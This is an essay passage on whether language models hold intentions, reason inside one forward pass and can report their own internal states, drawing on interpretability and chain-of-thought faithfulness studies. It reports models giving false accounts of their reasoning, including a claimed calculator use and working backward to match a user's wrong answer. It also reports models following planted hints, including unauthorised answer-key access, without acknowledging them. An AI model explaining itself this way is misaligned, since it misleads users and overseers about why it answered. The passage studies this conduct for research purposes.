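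A lasting effect would still fall short of commitment in Bratman's sense, which includes resistance to reconsideration. Suppose an agent slightly prefers one supplier to another, orders matching parts, and then learns that the second supplier has become marginally cheaper. An agent that compares the suppliers afresh at every step will switch, while a committed agent will stay with the first because switching would upset the rest of the plan. But even a committed agent should switch if the first supplier goes bankrupt. Researchers could compare how much new evidence it takes to reverse a choice with how much it would have taken to tip the choice in the first place. They would also have to allow for models' tendency to continue a text consistently. One way is to show a fresh instance the same half-finished plan, presented as a colleague's work. If that instance is just as reluctant to switch,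 the stability comes from the written plan.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, suggest that much of the stability does come from the text on the page. They had Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B write programs in two to four steps that the prompt listed, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another, whose combined output represented the next step. Given only this output, a separate run of the model correctly described the step in words about 60 percent of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line, and more than 90 percent of the time when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the code for the step began. When the researchers transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in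 that language.

The goal also lasted while the model wrote the code for the step. This needs explaining because information in a transformer can pass from one position to a later one only by moving up to a higher layer, so a state that forms in the upper layers soon runs out of layers and cannot travel across many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps reconstructing its goal by rereading the task list in the prompt, comparing it with the code so far and working out what remains. Consistent with this, when they changed what the heads read from the task list partway through a step, the model switched to a different step.

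A person can also work from a list in this way, but someone who has decided to catch a train will usually still go if she loses her reminder note. On this account, the model's intention lasts only as long as the text that states it. That text can serve one function Bratman gives to intentions, which is to store the result of earlier deliberation. But it does little to prevent reconsideration if the model derives its goal again at every step. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles.

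The model that looked for Front Row got past a failed search by writing a sentence that named a new title and then searching for that title. "It decided to try another title" is accurate if "decision" means the command that the program carried out. A researcher could test whether the model had settled on the title before it wrote the sentence by restarting it many times from the failed search and counting how often it chose the same one. To test whether the sentence then committed the model to the search, the researcher could add a slightly more promising title to the list of results just after the model writes the sentence, and see whether it still searches for the one it named.

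## How much internal reasoning a model can be said to do

Someone who reads the Front Row record might also say the model reasoned that the page must have a longer title. That sentence can mean four different things, and people easily confuse them.

A shorter example separates them better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An observer who says that the model reasoned that Dallas is in Texas could mean any of the following:

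| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this would be for Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can decode the information | A probe that works on new prompts and does better than a classifier that sees only the text | A probe reads "Texas" from the activations |
| The information affects the output | An intervention on it that changes the output | Suppressing "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely |
| The model reached the answer through this step | Replacing the intermediate result produces the answer that fits the replacement | Putting California in place of Texas produces "Sacramento" |
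| The model can report the step | An account that changes when the step changes, and that the model could not have inferred from its own text | Asked before it answers, the model names the state that the researchers put in |

A model's activations can carry information that has no effect on its output, as the probing studies showed. Information can also affect an answer without being a step towards it. For example, a representation of "Texas" might make every Texan city slightly more likely, while the answer "Austin" came from a memorised sentence about Dallas. A model may also be unable to report some of the steps it went through, and its description of its reasoning can include steps it never took.

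### Tracing steps inside the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million units, called features, to stand in for part of the network. Each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a request for a capital. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the output. This gave them a hypothesis about the original network, which they tested by suppressing or activating features in that network.

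In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. But such a link seems to exist too, because the tracing found direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore reasoned by way of Texas, although this was only one of the routes to "Austin".

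The model also planned rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model word the line differently so that it ended in "habit". Such interventions had no effect at other positions. In a test on 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the others or the model does not always plan.

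To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was about 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the network.

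The features for adding 6 and 9 were active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6, the year before the journal was founded ends in 9, and the right answer is 1995. When the researchers put in the features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

When it computed the sum, the model went through real intermediate steps but gave a false account of them. This is a reason not to use a model's account of its calculation as evidence of how it calculated, but it does not show that the model did not calculate.

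These examples were chosen because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of the mechanism. Their method also takes as given which earlier words the network attends to, although much of the computation can go into determining this. The study shows that a network can take several steps before producing a token, but not how often it does.

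### How much fits into one pass

A language model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes a token. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom again only if the model writes a token, which then enters the network as input. Any chain of dependent steps too long for the layers therefore has to pass through written text.

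Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. They count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, in which each has to wait for the one before it. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions, for example, but only three rounds if one adds them in pairs, so its depth is 3. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculated that the depth of the computation between one token and the next is at most

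$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and for the largest Gemma 3 model the figure is 11,662. A single step of ordinary reasoning would take many of these operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth of the small model. A longer prompt therefore lets a network do more things side by side, but hardly any more things in sequence.

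To name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died, one must first find the age (37), then the state (Nebraska), then the flower (goldenrod). Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has 60 layers and needs 20 for each lookup. It has just enough layers to name the flower without writing any intermediate steps, but too few for a question with a fourth lookup. If it first writes "37", that number enters at the bottom layer, and all 60 layers are available for finding the state.

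The Pushkin question comes from a test by Ryan Greenblatt, described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Gemini answered the Pushkin question correctly. With four lookups, every model was at or near chance. One such question requires finding Che Guevara's age at death (39), the actress who won at the Academy Awards of that number (Elizabeth Taylor), the day of the month she was born (the 27th), and the state with that number (Florida). Gemini's accuracy fell by a little under half between two lookups and three. If it had fallen by the same proportion with a fourth, it would have been about 19 percent. The steeper drop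 to near chance would be expected if the network had no room for a fourth lookup, though the longer questions may also involve more obscure facts.

Difficulty with recall explains part of the result. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-step question and over 75 percent of the four-step ones. Models were also better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same length. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 always gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which can be looked up in parallel. But Opus 4.5 was wrong all 128 times it was asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

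The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini got 46 percent with two lookups and 18 percent with three. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not carry intermediate results as written reasoning does. It gave the network more positions to compute at, without adding any layers. Gemini's figures are also somewhat uncertain, because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to work around this and thought there was a small chance that some hidden reasoning had gone undetected.

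A correct answer might still come from a shortcut in the training data. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. No training document can combine an invented fact with another fact, so a correct combination has to come from reasoning. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Their success is good behavioural evidence of an intermediate step, obtained without access to the activations. Their failure suggests that a fact learned in a brief round of training may be harder to use than one that appeared many times in pretraining.

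The limit depends on the design of the network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Other designs could remove the limit. In an experiment by Shibo Hao and colleagues, a network fed its last list of numbers back in as its next input. A 60-layer network that did this could pass a result through 60 layers at each of 100,000 positions, or six million layers in all, without writing a readable word.

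Even in a standard model, the argument does not guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as a readable interruption if it got its meaning from pretraining and nobody has since altered the system to treat it as another kind of data. They accept that later training can make the reasoning text hard to follow without changing the measure.

The limit on sequential steps narrows what anyone should say about a model's immediate answer. A model that instantly prefers one drug to another may well have weighed four attributes, because it can compute their contributions in parallel and add them up. It can hardly have followed an argument with hundreds of steps that each depend on the last, though it can do so when it writes out its work at length.

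### Written steps and the influences they omit

Writing out a step is different from reporting one. If a model writes "37" and then names Nebraska, the written number may itself be the intermediate result. A researcher can test this by changing it to 38 and seeing whether the model names Colorado. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in similar experiments in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

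Readers cannot easily tell from a model's written reasoning alone which steps matter. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied mathematics problems that five models usually got wrong without written reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning once it was sufficient for the right answer, then removed as many sentences as they could while keeping the answer right at least four times out of five. When they chose what to remove by measuring each sentence's influence inside the network, between 18 and 31 percent of the sentences were enough, on average. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose by reading the text, more sentences had to stay than when sentences were removed at random.

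The researchers also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was removable. The probes were right at least 80 percent of the time, even though they used only what the network had computed by the end of that sentence. Gemini, reading the text, was right at most 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The activations therefore contained information about a step's importance that was hard to get from the text. However, a removable sentence may still have contributed to the reasoning. It may have led the model to write a later sentence that contains its result. The earlier sentence can then be removed, even though the model might never have written the later one without it.

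Some written steps are plainly not how the model got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the network computed the square root of 64, as the model wrote. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and tracing the network's activity showed no calculation. The third problem was to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The network divided 4 by 5, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied it by 5 to reach the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written steps changed to fit it. On the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

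This last case is an example of a wider problem. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

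Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. For example, a hint might claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used per token was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged hints. Models acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4 percent of the time, but the hint about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

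DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young thinks that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement could all have contributed. The standard makes a large difference. The main figures come from a judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave 82.6 percent overall. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the judge model gave 53.9 percent and the second method gave 97.3 percent. Presumably many texts mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer as though it stood on its own merits. Such a text shows that a hint was present, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the model chose that answer.

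The final answer users see is often less informative than the reasoning text. A word search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Closed models have similar gaps. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed wrong hints on medical questions in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

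These results are consistent with the limit on a single pass. A model has to write out a long proof because the steps depend on each other. It can pick up a professor's opinion from the prompt without writing anything down, because doing so takes very little depth. The written reasoning can therefore be necessary for the answer and still leave out something that determined it. Hint experiments mostly measure such omissions and provide less evidence about whether the written steps of a difficult calculation contributed to the answer.

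### Asking a model about its own states

A model whose explanations are unreliable might still be able to report something simpler about its internal state. The evidence comes mainly from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). "Introspection" is another word that, as LaCroix and colleagues complain, keeps its everyday associations when researchers give it a technical meaning. Lindsey's definition has four requirements. The model's description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state described. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so meets the first requirement but not the second. The state must also affect the description internally, not just through the model drawing conclusions from its own output. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before saying so, though Lindsey had only indirect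 evidence for this last requirement.

The experiment steered the model with vectors for 50 words. The model read that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success if the model first said that it noticed something and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" several times could infer from its own text what the researcher had done.

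At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, so a report of an injection is strong evidence that there was one. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because if half of all trials contained one, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 percent, of the trials without a successful report would still contain one.

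Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model say yes more often, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with no. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt did not explain the experiment, Opus 4.1 reported experiencing something unusual in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept. Base models, and some variants of the models trained to avoid refusing requests, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

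Later work has supported the finding that models detect injections, but has cast doubt on how well they identify them. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the experiment in large open-weight models. These models could detect that something was abnormal but often could not identify it, and they tended to guess a common, concrete word.

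In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread. The model's judgement that it had meant the word depended on an earlier internal state, as a real report should, but the reason it gave did not.

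In these experiments, researchers planted a single concept in a model and asked whether it was there. They did not ask the model how it had reached an answer. In the addition example, researchers did ask for the model's method, and it failed to report it. To show that a model can report a step, researchers could replace Texas with California in the Dallas example and ask, before the model answers, which state it is thinking of. They would have to rule out that the question merely prompts the model to name whichever state is most active. To avoid this problem, Lindsey preferred to ask whether the model noticed anything unexpected.

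### Mistaken explanations in people

People also give confident but false accounts of their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen.

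The shoppers left out what had influenced them, as models do with hints. The people with the wrong photograph behaved much like the model that found a reason for having said "bread", or like the steered models in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, which justified tool calls that the researchers had induced. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outside observer would. People can give false explanations and still reason, so a model's false explanation does not show that it did no reasoning.

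Some contrast between people and models remains. A person adding 36 and 59 by carrying has access to the intermediate results as she works. If interrupted, she can say that she has got to 15 and is about to carry the 1, and her next step will confirm it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition described a carry that, as far as the tracing shows, never took place. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that improved its answers. Nothing in this process made its explanation match its method. A child usually learns the method and its description together, although an adult who has since memorised the sum may also describe the method from school without having used it.

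The experiments also don't show whether people or models explain themselves better overall. Psychologists designed the stocking and photograph experiments so that the real cause would be hard to notice, while Young's prompts stated the hints. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions with the same hints, and judge their explanations by the same standard. Even then, researchers could check the model's explanation by tracing and editing the computation behind it, which they can rarely do for a person.
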